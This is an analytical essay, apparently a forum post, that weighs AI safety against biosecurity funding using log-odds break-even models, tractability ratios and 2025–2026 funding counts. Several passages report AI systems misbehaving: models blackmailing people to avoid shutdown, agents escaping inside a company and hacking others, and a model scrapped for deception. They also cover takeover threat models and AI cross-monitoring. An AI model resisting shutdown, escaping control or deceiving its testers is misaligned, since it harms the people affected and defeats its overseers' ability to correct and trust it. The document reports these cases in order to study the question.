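Many people care about both those years and the long future, so their discount should be partial. Let w be the share of the value of preventing a terminal pandemic that remains even if AI later ends humanity's prospects. The factor on biosecurity work is then 1 − p + w × p instead of 1 − p. With b at 1 in 30, r at 3 and the small discount on AI work unchanged, biosecurity regains the lead when p exceeds 94% if w is one half, 98.9% if w is a tenth, and 99.9% if w is a hundredth. For longtermists, w is far smaller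 than a hundredth because a few decades are a tiny part of the future they hope for, so their upper break-even point is too close to certainty to guide any real decision.

### Is anything above 1% enough?

If AI safety were ahead at every plausible value of p, nobody would need a careful estimate of p to choose between the fields. LessWrong user harsimony takes roughly this view in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Harsimony argues that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers each carry a risk below 1%, so an AI risk above 1% is enough to make AI the most important, and a more exact estimate between 1% and 99% changes little.

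The commenter Dagon objected, as Futerman did to Campos, that tractability matters as well as size. The author agreed, and knew of no work that tried to estimate how much particular projects reduce P(doom).

Under the log-odds rule, a p above 1% settles the choice only if r × b is 1% or less. The break-even points for a few combinations are:

| b | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
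| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 3.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 33% | Biosecurity ahead at every p |

If b is 0.1%, the 1% rule works even if biosecurity work is up to ten times as effective as AI work. If b is 1%, the rule works only if biosecurity work is no more effective than AI work. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, it works only if biosecurity work is less than a third as effective.

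Its premise about pandemics is also contested. According to *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, many leading effective altruists put the existential risk from biological causes by 2100 between 1.0% and 3.3%, though the post calls those estimates a bit too high. Dagon suspected that harsimony got below 1% by not counting the collapse of civilisation or the death of 90% of humanity as existential. The usual definition also excludes such events, provided the survivors eventually rebuild.

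Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but still bet that a number of generalists (people good at things like operations and conceptual research) should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. Cotra's reasons were that biosecurity is much more neglected and has straightforward projects that could remove a large part of the problem, which are harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety. On those estimates, the log-odds rule implies that a generalist must be between 7 and 30 times as effective in biosecurity to justify the move. Cotra gave no figure for this, and said that biosecurity was outside their main area and that they had partly relied on others for the size of the biological risk.

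Cutting AI risk from 10% to 1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which makes the expected value of the future 1.1 times as large. Cutting it from 99% to 90% raises that chance from 1% to 10%, which makes the expected value ten times as large. Another of harsimony's arguments is that both cuts multiply the value by ten, so the starting point hardly matters. Here harsimony confuses the ratio with the difference, which is nine percentage points in both cases. Both cuts also divide the odds of catastrophe by 11. But the starting point still matters for the alternative, because a percentage point off b is worth 90 times as much when p is 10% as when it is 99%.

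Carl Shulman, who described prioritisation as part of their work, disagreed with the whole approach. Shulman would prefer reliable, widely credible estimates of P(doom) to billions of dollars for risk reduction. Such estimates would help to set budgets across causes and, more importantly, to determine whether some actions do good or harm. For example, careful developers might do good by racing ahead of people who would misuse advanced AI if accidental catastrophe is unlikely, but the same race could be disastrous if it is likely. The reply was that a 1% chance of extinction should already make companies and governments very cautious, which may be true but doesn't settle whether losing the race would be worse.

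Shulman is right about budgets even where AI safety is clearly ahead of biosecurity. Under the log-odds rule, a unit of AI safety work does about 25 times as much good if the probability of catastrophe is 50% as it does if the probability is 1% or 99%. A funder weighing AI safety against poverty relief, or against saving money for later, needs to know which of these probabilities is closest to the truth.

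At least one funder offered to pay for this information. In 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, estimated a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control if people developed AGI by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour in any job. The fund offered $500,000 for analysis that moved its estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for analysis that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It explained that changes to its main assumptions about AI could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed.

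Those prizes bore little relation to the information's value for choosing between AI safety and biosecurity. If AGI is certain to arrive, b is 1 in 30 and r is 3, a fall from 15% to 7% would have put biosecurity ahead, and a rise to 35% would have nearly quadrupled AI safety's lead. But the lead is the same at 75% as at 35%, because both are equally far from the peak at 55%. The larger prize makes more sense for the fund's other decisions, such as how much to spend on AI.

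One can also roughly estimate the dollar value of a reliable figure for p. Take a funder who thinks the right value of p is equally likely to be 3% or 30%, again with b at 1 in 30 and r at 3. Without more information, AI safety is the better bet. If the funder could learn the right value first, they would switch to biosecurity in the 3% case, and the expected good done by their budget would rise by 28%. With constant returns, that is equivalent to adding $280 million to a $1 billion budget. To be worth $2 billion for this choice alone, the figure would have to guide about $7 billion of spending. If the two candidate values were 30% and 90%, the figure would be worth nothing for this choice, since AI safety is ahead at both.

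*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)* criticizes Shulman for naming no thresholds at which decisions should change. For this decision, the threshold under the log-odds rule is r × b. If that is 10%, an estimate of 20% to 80% is precise enough, but an estimate of 5% to 20% is not, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends that most people give a range, because a single figure implies more precision than their forecasting ability supports.

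## When a high estimate means the problem is hard to change

Under the log-odds rule, AI safety work does more than biosecurity at every p above the break-even point. The rule assumes that a unit of AI work shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount whether p is 5% or 95%. Many people who put p at 95% would reject that assumption. They expect a catastrophe partly because they doubt that the available research will help, and if that doubt is strong enough, biosecurity can again do more.

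### A true upper break-even point

Biosecurity overtakes AI work again at high values of p only if the percentage points that AI work removes shrink faster than the survival discount. If the effect of AI work is proportional to p(1 − p)² instead of the log-odds rule's p(1 − p), a unit of work shifts the log-odds by c × (1 − p). That shift is half of c when p is 50% and a tenth of c when p is 90%.

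If biosecurity work still shifts its own log-odds by r × c, AI work is ahead when

p(1 − p) > r × b.

With b at 1 in 30 and r at 3, AI work does more good than biosecurity work only when p is between about 11% and 89%. At a p of 99%, biosecurity work does ten times as much good as AI work, whereas under the log-odds rule biosecurity work does about a tenth as much. Once r passes 7.5, AI work never does more good than biosecurity work.

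An analyst who forgets the survival discount on biosecurity gets nearly the same range, because dropping it changes the comparison just as much as adding a second discount to AI work. Dropping the discount is a mistake for a longtermist, but adding one to AI work could be correct, depending on how research works.

The position of the upper break-even point depends heavily on how fast the effect fades. These are the results for other powers of 1 − p, with b at 1 in 30:

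| Effect of AI work is proportional to | AI work ahead at r = 3 when p is between | AI work never ahead if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 10% and 100% | 30 |
| p(1 − p)^1.5 | 10.6% and 99.0% | 11.5 |
| p(1 − p)² | 11.3% and 88.7% | 7.5 |
| p(1 − p)³ | 13.3% and 58.7% | 4.4 |

The lower break-even point hardly moves. Someone with a p of 15% can ignore the question, but someone with a p of 90% can't.

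### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017), to explain why a bad outlook is hard to improve. Amber has invested in a start-up that builds trading drones, and its head sees little need for security. She hopes that good advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that progress multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, and the project would still almost certainly fail. If the chance were already 15%, Coral says, looking for improvements would make sense.

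The probability of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against log-odds. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. Multiplying the odds of success by five raises a one-in-a-million chance by 0.0004 percentage points and a 15% chance by 32 points, about 80,000 times as much.

Coral advises giving up on what nobody can save. This is good advice for an investor, who can move the money to a company whose prospects don't depend on the drones. But the long-run value of biosecurity depends on humanity surviving AI. If the chance of surviving AI were one in a million, multiplying it by five would make the expected future five times as valuable, while eliminating a 1 in 30 biological risk would add only 3.4%.

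In 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that the right goal is to maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival. Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises Yudkowsky's reasoning as the view that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy for it. Ladish objected mainly to the mindset Yudkowsky recommended, "dying with dignity", which Ladish found demotivating.

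Log-odds are a useful measure of progress because an optimist and a pessimist can agree on how far a discovery shifts the log-odds of catastrophe, even if they disagree about how much it lowers the probability.

Aiming for the largest average change in log-odds can mislead anyone who is unsure of p, the probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose someone is 90% confident that p is 99.9% and gives the other 10% to p being 50%. If a project shifts the log-odds by the same small amount in both cases, about 97% of the expected reduction in p comes from the 50% case. That case would account for only 10% of the average change in log-odds. A pessimist who wants humanity to survive should therefore plan mostly for the possibility that their estimate of p is too high.

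There is also reason to doubt that work keeps shifting the log-odds by a fixed amount. Owen Cotton-Barratt's earlier *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that people solve a problem completely once their work on it reaches a threshold. To apply this to AI, suppose that humanity survives if luck covers the gap between the research it needs and the research it can expect to have. If luck follows a logistic distribution, equal reductions in the gap shift the log-odds by equal amounts. When the gap is wide, the chance of survival is small, and each such reduction multiplies it by nearly the same factor.

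A distribution with a heavier tail, in which enormous strokes of luck are less rare, gives a different result. If the chance of survival is one divided by the number of steps in the gap, a gap of 10 steps gives a 10% chance, and one step of progress raises it to 11.1%, a proportional gain of 11%. With a gap of 100 steps, one step raises the chance from 1% to about 1.01%, a proportional gain of 1%. At high values of p this is the p(1 − p)² pattern, since the absolute gain from a step is roughly the square of the chance of survival. A pessimist therefore has a reason to switch to biosecurity if survival would take a huge surprise that present work barely makes more likely, but not if it would come from many modest improvements that each multiply a small chance.

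Holden Karnofsky replied to the pessimists in 2023 that humanity is not at the bottom of the curve. He put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the communities working to prevent it stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He argued that developers might get by with fairly simple precautions, such as training AI systems to check one another for dangerous behaviour, and that safe systems of roughly human ability could then do much of the remaining safety research.

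Karnofsky considered three objections: AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone could use it this way, human-level systems might already have ambitious aims of their own, or a few misaligned systems might win even when safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely. He also thought that humanity could be doomed even if safety work went as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and could be fine even if it went about as badly as possible. On this view, an estimate of p includes some worlds in which safety work makes no difference to the outcome, along with those in which it does.

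### Forethought's hidden-difficulty model

*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, expresses this as a formula. It opens with the example of a campaign for a bill in a city council. If the councillors are undecided, the bill may have even odds, and lobbying could change the result. If they will all follow a mayor who has already decided, and the campaigners don't know which way, the odds are still even, but lobbying will probably achieve nothing.

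To separate these cases for a whole civilisation, Forethought imagines running many copies of the present world with differences too small for anyone to notice. The share of copies that reach a given outcome is its "objective" chance. Effort E changes that chance according to

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(B + αE)),

where B is the log-odds without extra effort and α is how far a unit of effort shifts them. This is the log-odds rule again, so a small extra unit changes the chance by α × p(1 − p). The formula is symmetrical, so p can be the chance of survival, as in the paper, or the chance of catastrophe, as here.

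Nobody knows the objective chance, so the expected effect is α times the average of p(1 − p) over all the values p might have. Write m for the mean of p and V for its variance, a measure of how widely the possible values spread. The average of p² is m² + V, which gives

expected effect = α × [m(1 − m) − V].

Uncertainty about the objective chance p can therefore only lower the expected effect of work. The effect is greatest when p is known exactly and zero when p must be either 0 or 1, because the outcome is then already settled.

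For an overall estimate of 50%, the bracket is 0.25 if the objective chance is known to be 50%. If every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the bracket falls by a third, to 0.167. It falls by half, to 0.125, under the Jeffreys prior, a standard distribution that gives the most weight to values near 0% and 100%, and which Forethought uses as its starting point for near-total ignorance. The paper calls such penalties strikingly small, even for distributions in which the outcome looks almost predetermined.

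The paper itself is about how to choose between survival and flourishing, which it defines as reaching a mostly great future after surviving. Its best-guess distribution for the chance of flourishing puts most of the weight near zero, perhaps 10% on chances between 10% and 95%, and a small bump near certainty. Uncertainty this wide lowers the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%.

Forethought expects a smaller penalty for work on survival, because people know more about it. Nuclear near misses are evidence that survival was never guaranteed. It is also easy to describe a way to survive. For example, technology could mostly stall at its present level and then advance only with caution. Applying both penalties roughly doubles the estimated value of survival work relative to flourishing work, so if flourishing work keeps 40% of its expected effect, survival work keeps about 80%.

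The paper's model multiplies the chance of surviving by the chance of then flourishing, so a low chance of one reduces the value of work on the other. The survival discount reduces the value of biosecurity work in the same way. Forethought concludes that people working on one factor should act as if they were optimistic about the others.

The same advice applies within biosecurity. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. One pandemic project would cut b by 0.03 percentage points in the safer world and 0.01 in the more dangerous one. Another would cut it by 0.01 points in the safer world and 0.04 in the more dangerous one. The second project cuts b by more on average, 0.025 points against 0.02. After the survival discount, the first is more than twice as good, because its larger cut comes in the world that will probably survive AI.

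Forethought notes that the shift α varies enormously between problems, and that one unit of effort may shift the log-odds much further than the next. The formula that includes the variance also requires α to be independent of p. If the effect of AI work follows p(1 − p)², α shrinks as p rises and the formula no longer holds. The model therefore cannot show whether an upper break-even point of that kind exists, though it shows how uncertainty alone affects the comparison.

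Uncertainty about p lowers the expected effect of AI work but leaves the expected value of biosecurity work unchanged, because the average survival discount depends only on the mean of p. If b and the effectiveness of both kinds of work are the same in every possible world, AI work is ahead when

m − V/(1 − m) > r × b.

The left side is an average of p that weights each possible world by its chance of surviving AI. Forethought's figures imply an uncertainty penalty of roughly 20% for survival in general, which would raise the break-even estimate at an r of 3 from 10% to 12.5%. For flourishing, they imply a penalty of roughly 60%, which would raise the break-even estimate to 25%.

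### Doomed worlds and safe worlds

Suppose that in a share w of possible worlds AI destroys humanity's prospects whatever anyone does, and that in the rest the risk of this is q. The overall risk estimate is then w + (1 − w) × q. AI safety work achieves nothing in the doomed worlds, and neither does biosecurity work if only the long-term future counts. The comparison therefore depends only on the other worlds, and the advantage of AI safety work over biosecurity work is q/(r × b) whatever the value of w.

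Two people who both put p at 90% can for this reason have opposite priorities:

| Share of doomed worlds | Risk in the rest | AI's good ÷ biosecurity's, r = 1 | AI's good ÷ biosecurity's, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 27 | 9 |
| 50% | 80% | 24 | 8 |
| 80% | 50% | 15 | 5 |
| 88.9% | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| 89.7% | 3% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The person in the last row thinks AI will probably be fatal whatever anyone does, but that if this is wrong, AI is fairly safe. For this person, biosecurity work is slightly better than AI safety work at an r of 1 and more than three times as good at an r of 3. Someone with a p of 30% who thinks no worlds are doomed would instead rate AI safety work nine times as good as biosecurity at an r of 1. So a higher estimate can favour biosecurity, but only if the extra pessimism is about worlds that nobody can change and comes with more optimism about the others.

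Worlds where AI is safe whatever anyone does still affect the comparison, because biosecurity work keeps its full value in them. Suppose they make up 80% of possible worlds and the other 20% carry a 50% risk, for an overall estimate of 10%. AI work matters only in the risky 20%, where biosecurity work keeps half its value. At an r of 1, AI work does 1.7 times as much good as biosecurity work, compared with three times as much if the risk were known to be 10%. At an r of 3, a known 10% risk is exactly the break-even point, but with this mixture biosecurity work does 1.8 times as much good as AI work.

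Many people probably give some weight to each kind of world. If a third of worlds are doomed, a third are safe and the remaining third carry a 50% risk, the overall estimate is 50%. AI work then does five times as much good as biosecurity work at an r of 1, rather than the 15 times that the log-odds rule gives for a known 50% risk. The safe third accounts for the whole drop from 15 to 5, because biosecurity work helps in those worlds and AI work doesn't.

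Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to take an estimate apart. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

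The risk is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the layers before it have failed, as with the three layers of defence against extinction. If each of the four layers has a 10% chance of holding, the risk is 66%. It falls to 6.25% if each has a 50% chance, and to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. These figures are broader than p because they cover a few thousand years and include misuse. We can still use the method to sort possible worlds by how much effort they require of us, since the scientific barriers require almost none and the other three layers require a great deal.

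Most safety work strengthens one layer at a time. Suppose a unit of work shifts the log-odds of failure in a single layer by c, rather than the log-odds of p as a whole. If each layer has a 50% chance of success and r is 1, AI work and biosecurity work do equal good, whereas under the log-odds rule applied to the whole risk, AI work does 1.9 times as much good. If each layer has a 10% chance of success, AI work does 5.7 times as much good instead of 20 times. As that chance approaches zero, the ratio levels off at 7.5 instead of 30. There is still no upper break-even point, but if r is above 7.5, biosecurity work does more good at every level of risk.

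Cappelen and colleagues also describe how safety work could backfire. In their example, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Without that shock, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the measure and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since any one accident may do little to bring about a ban. But someone who thinks a ban is the only layer that might work should expect less from preventing accidents than from making a ban more likely.

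### Is alignment easy, workable or hopeless?

The Anthropic researcher Chris Olah drew a graph that places the difficulty of making AI safe on a scale from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a famously hard problem in computer science. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) to argue that making AI safe could still turn out to be hard. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but people can still read and check what these models do, and Hubinger expects the real difficulty to begin when they can't.

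At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text, would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment, and later lowered this to 1–5%. Hubinger was more worried about training AI systems to pursue long-term goals in the real world, because such training rewards gathering resources and power, and in 2024 put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from it at 20–25%. In late 2025, Hubinger wrote that developers had done too little of this training for anyone to know whether the worry was justified.

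One comment under *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* disputed this reading. The commenter argued that we have already learned something about the hard part from the training methods behind today's systems, which is that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. If so, more of the possible worlds are safe, and the case for biosecurity is stronger. Michael Dickens, however, argued in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that humanity could fail even an easy test unless governments and developers take extinction more seriously. In the mixture, a world where the problem is technically easy is then not necessarily safe, and q could still be high.

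Jan Leike of Anthropic was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour in another while a third judges the result. On this measure its models improved greatly between May and November 2025. A modest set of training examples almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

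This is evidence that safety work changes the odds, at least for systems that people can still understand. Leike thinks aligning much more capable systems is an unsolved problem, and hopes to build an AI researcher as good as humans at working on it. A reader replied that such researchers would all be copies of a few closely related models, so they might make the same subtle mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them.

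Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) concluded that more capable models were also better aligned, but that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

Later events gave pessimists more examples to cite. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount how OpenAI's agents got loose inside the company in May, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. In the autumn, OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports the reaction of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and takes its title from his view of the larger problem.

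Failures like these do not directly show whether work is worthwhile. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them, without knowing how hard the problem is. When an attempt fails, the approach may have been bad or the problem may be hard. A deceptive model could mean that developers need a different training method, or that no method within reach would work. In the first case, p is high today but could be lowered. The Astra case also shows that tests can catch deception and that a company will sometimes act on the result.

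Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but he does not treat the outcome as settled. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the safety organisation Resolution, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superhuman AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yet in *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. They expect extinction if developers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, so their high estimate depends on what governments do.

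Policy may therefore be able to save a world that technical research cannot. A donor who shares MIRI's view should compare biosecurity with AI policy work, and count a world as doomed only if neither research nor policy could save it. Biosecurity would again be the better choice if policy work also had almost no effect, or if the risk were small in the worlds that policy could still change, but MIRI doesn't argue for either of these claims.

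Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the risk is unusually open to change. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he believes it depends strongly on how hard people try, and that political will and investment in safety could reduce it to 7%. If a large effort achieved that, and the 7% was a known risk rather than a mixture of safe and dangerous worlds, the next unit of work would do more good in biosecurity than in AI safety at an r of 3, but less at an r of 1 or 2.

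## How much further biosecurity money might go

An r of 3 could come entirely from biosecurity having a third of AI safety's budget, because the same grant would then be three times larger relative to what the field already has. Pandemics would not have to be an easier problem than AI. Budgets are fairly easy to compare, but it is much harder to know what each field could achieve with more money.

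### Where r comes from

Suppose each doubling of a field's resources lowers the log-odds of its catastrophe by a fixed amount, k. Raising a budget from $50 million to $100 million then achieves as much as raising it from $500 million to $1 billion. If a field spends S dollars, one more dollar lowers the log-odds by about k/(0.69 × S), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Dividing this quantity for biosecurity by the same quantity for AI safety gives

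r = (k for biosecurity ÷ k for AI safety) × (AI safety spending ÷ biosecurity spending).

If a doubling achieves the same in both fields and AI safety spends three times as much, r is 3.

Under the log-odds rule, biosecurity is ahead when p is below r × b. If doublings are equally effective, that condition becomes

p ÷ AI safety spending < b ÷ biosecurity spending,

so the next dollar does more in the field with more risk per dollar already spent.

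Each field's total spending to date might be a better measure of its resources than its annual budget, because research from earlier years still counts. If both fields have grown at the same rate, the ratio between them is the same on both measures.

### How much tractability can differ

Thomas Kwa, who told Futerman that tractability rarely differs by orders of magnitude, has argued that doubling the resources spent on a problem achieves a fairly similar amount in most fields. Kwa defines tractability as the expected share of a problem that one doubling would solve, and takes 10% as a baseline. If a problem were ten times more tractable than that, one doubling would solve it completely, and Kwa thinks such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. If a problem were ten times less tractable, solving a tenth of it would be expected to take ten doublings, or about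 1,000 times the present resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than this on most problems that have a solution. For example, with 1,000 times the resources, it would have much more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars.

Most problems worth analysing should therefore fall within a 100-fold range of tractability. Futerman's toy example, in which AI risk was 10,000 times less tractable than biological risk, falls outside this range if Futerman meant tractability in this sense. But the range is too wide to settle the comparison. If AI safety receives five times as much money as biosecurity, r could be anywhere from 0.05 to 500.

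The argument also assumes logarithmic returns, and Kwa lists cases where that assumption fails. Clearing a huge pile of trash has roughly constant returns, since each dollar pays for the same amount of hauling until the pile is gone. Other problems may have no solution even in theory, or nobody may have a plan for solving them, as with teleportation.

Both exceptions could matter here. Stockpiling masks is like hauling trash in that the next million dollars buys about as many masks whether the existing budget is $10 million or $100 million. The neglect of biosecurity makes it more likely that nobody has bought the masks yet, but it doesn't by itself make buying them more effective. And someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that no plausible strategy for alignment exists would consider alignment closer to teleportation than to a typical problem, at least until a strategy appears.

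### Counting the money

Coefficient Giving publishes figures for both fields. Its AI total covers technical safety, security and field-building. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical AI safety alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, leans further towards AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum user's analysis, estimates that the fund recommended about $29.4 million for AI and $2.6 million for biosecurity. The user assigned each of the 89 recommended organisations to one or two causes based on its website, then averaged a low and a high estimate for each cause. Pairing the low estimate for one field with the high estimate for the other gives a ratio of AI to biosecurity funding between 9.8 and 13.6.

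Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the broadest count of AI safety funding. Its entries for 13 funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. They exclude safety spending by AI companies and governments, and they count some money twice when one funder gives through another. Manifund's figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is also higher because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

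| Count for 2025 | AI safety | Biosecurity | r if doublings are equally effective | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, technical AI safety only | $157m | $65m | 2.4 | 8% |
| Coefficient, wider AI count | $351m | $65m | 5.4 | 18% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29.4m | $2.6m | 11 | 38% |
| Both funders together | $380m | $68m | 5.6 | 19% |
| Manifund's AI total, both funders' biosecurity | $566m | $68m | 8.4 | 28% |

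The break-even points use the log-odds rule and Ord's 1 in 30 for b. The last row overstates r because it includes many funders of AI safety but only two of biosecurity. An r of about 5.5 is a reasonable central figure for philanthropic money. With that r and Ord's 10% for AI, the next dollar would do about 1.8 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety.

The ratio of AI funding to biosecurity funding did not clearly change in 2026. Coefficient's $150 million for biosecurity covers only the months to early September, while its $1 billion for AI is a forecast for the whole year. The year's ratio would be about 4.4 if biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, or 6.7 if they stopped.

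The labels are becoming less reliable, however. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026 and counts all of it as AI safety. But the foundation's programme includes protection against biological threats, and in July it announced a head of "bio-resilience". Counting any of this money as biosecurity instead would lower r, because it would shrink the larger AI safety budget and enlarge the smaller biosecurity budget.

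For someone choosing a career, the number of people in each field may matter more than the money. By one estimate, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked on technical research. People in biosecurity are harder to count because many who work on ordinary outbreaks also help prevent the worst ones. If the equivalent of 200 people worked full-time on the worst pandemics, AI safety would have 5.5 times as many people, the same as the ratio of money. If it were 100 people, AI safety would have 11 times as many.

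### Why general biodefence budgets mislead

Governments spend far more on biological threats than philanthropists do. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that the US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017. Comparing that with $566 million for AI safety gives an r of 0.04 and a break-even point of about 0.15%, so AI safety work would do more than pandemic prevention at almost any p.

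But a dollar spent on general health security probably reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe much less than a dollar spent specifically on preventing one. Preparing for known diseases helps when one of them spreads, but may not help against a pathogen designed to defeat those preparations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment of how much the federal money had reduced the chance of biological attacks or natural pandemics.

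A better approach is to count each general dollar as a fraction of a targeted one. Adding the 2017 budget to the two funders' $68 million, at various fractions, gives:

| Value of a general dollar | Biosecurity total | r against Manifund's AI total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of a targeted dollar | $81m | 7.0 |
| 1% | $198m | 2.9 |
| 10% | $1.4bn | 0.4 |

Nobody knows the right fraction, and it matters more than any difference between the philanthropic counts. Someone who thinks ordinary public health spending does a tenth as much as targeted work against the worst pandemics should not regard biosecurity as the neglected field. The same correction applies to AI. Counting companies' internal safety teams would add to the larger budget and raise r again.

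### Ajeya Cotra's recommendation

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra advised some generalists to move from AI to biosecurity because Cotra thought biosecurity was more neglected and had more straightforward work to do. These reasons match the two parts of the formula. Cotra estimated AI risk at 20–30% and biological risk at 1–3%, so the move needs an r of between about 7 and 30 to break even, or 12.5 at the midpoints (25% and 2%).

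Coefficient's wider count gives an r of only 5.4 if doubling resources is equally effective in both fields, so neglectedness alone does not justify the advice. For the advice to hold, doubling biosecurity's resources would also have to shift the log-odds about 2.3 times as far as doubling AI safety's. Across the ranges, this multiple runs from 1.2 to 5.6.

None of these advantages is extreme by Kwa's standard, and there is some evidence that biosecurity has more projects ready to start. BlueDot Impact, which began by training people for AI safety and now funds work in both fields, lists concrete projects that it wants someone to start. According to Manifund, all ten projects on the list in November 2026 were in biosecurity, with AI safety projects still to come.

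Cotra suggested that people apply to work with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient's biosecurity programme, on starting and expanding organisations. The move would especially suit engineers and physical scientists, and people who want technical problems with clear feedback but are a poor fit for machine-learning research. A background in biology would help less than many people assume. Cotra also meant the suggestion for people who found it hard to tell whether their AI work was important or even beneficial. A person's own skills could easily matter more than a twofold or threefold difference in average impact between the two fields.

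The estimate for biology came largely from Snyder-Beattie, who told 80,000 Hours that there was a 1% to 3% chance of a catastrophe that would threaten human survival. This may overstate b, because humanity could survive such a catastrophe. If it survived half of them, the midpoint for b would be 1% and the r that Cotra's advice requires would rise to 25.

Other definitions could lower the required r. Eli Lifland asked in the comments whether the biological figure included pandemics that AI helps to cause. Cotra guessed that it covered people using AI to cause a pandemic, deliberately or by accident, but not a misaligned AI using a pathogen to take over. Since biodefence might also hinder such a takeover, the comparison was slightly unfair to biosecurity. Cotra did not say how much of the 20–30% for AI came from misalignment. If p were only 15%, the required r at the midpoint for b would fall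 to 7.5.

Lifland also thought the comparison left out other reasons to work on AI, such as making the future better if humanity survives. Cotra agreed that someone well suited to that work had a stronger reason to stay in AI, but said most generalists in the field worked on takeover or ordinary misuse, where the comparison with biosecurity was fairly direct.

David Thorstad made the more basic objection that he saw little evidence for any existential risk from biology and had struggled to get people to describe a plausible scenario. Snyder-Beattie replied with one example, mirror life, a hypothetical kind of synthetic organism that natural immune systems might have little defence against. The example shows that the risk may exist, but not that its probability is 2% rather than 0.02%. At 0.02%, Cotra's advice would need an r of 1,250.

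### The four-pillar plan

Snyder-Beattie's plan appears in *The four pillars*, which Coefficient's biosecurity team published in the same month as Cotra's advice. Because it is difficult to prepare for an engineered threat that nobody has seen before, the plan relies on general defences that should work against nearly any pathogen: protective equipment, cleaner buildings, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until scientists can develop the fourth.

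Protective equipment is the most concrete part of the plan, which calls for reusable respirators that critical workers could get within 24 hours. These workers would keep power, water and hospitals running while everyone else stayed at home. Estimates of how many workers the United States would need range from 12 million to 45 million. The team thinks the country could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million.

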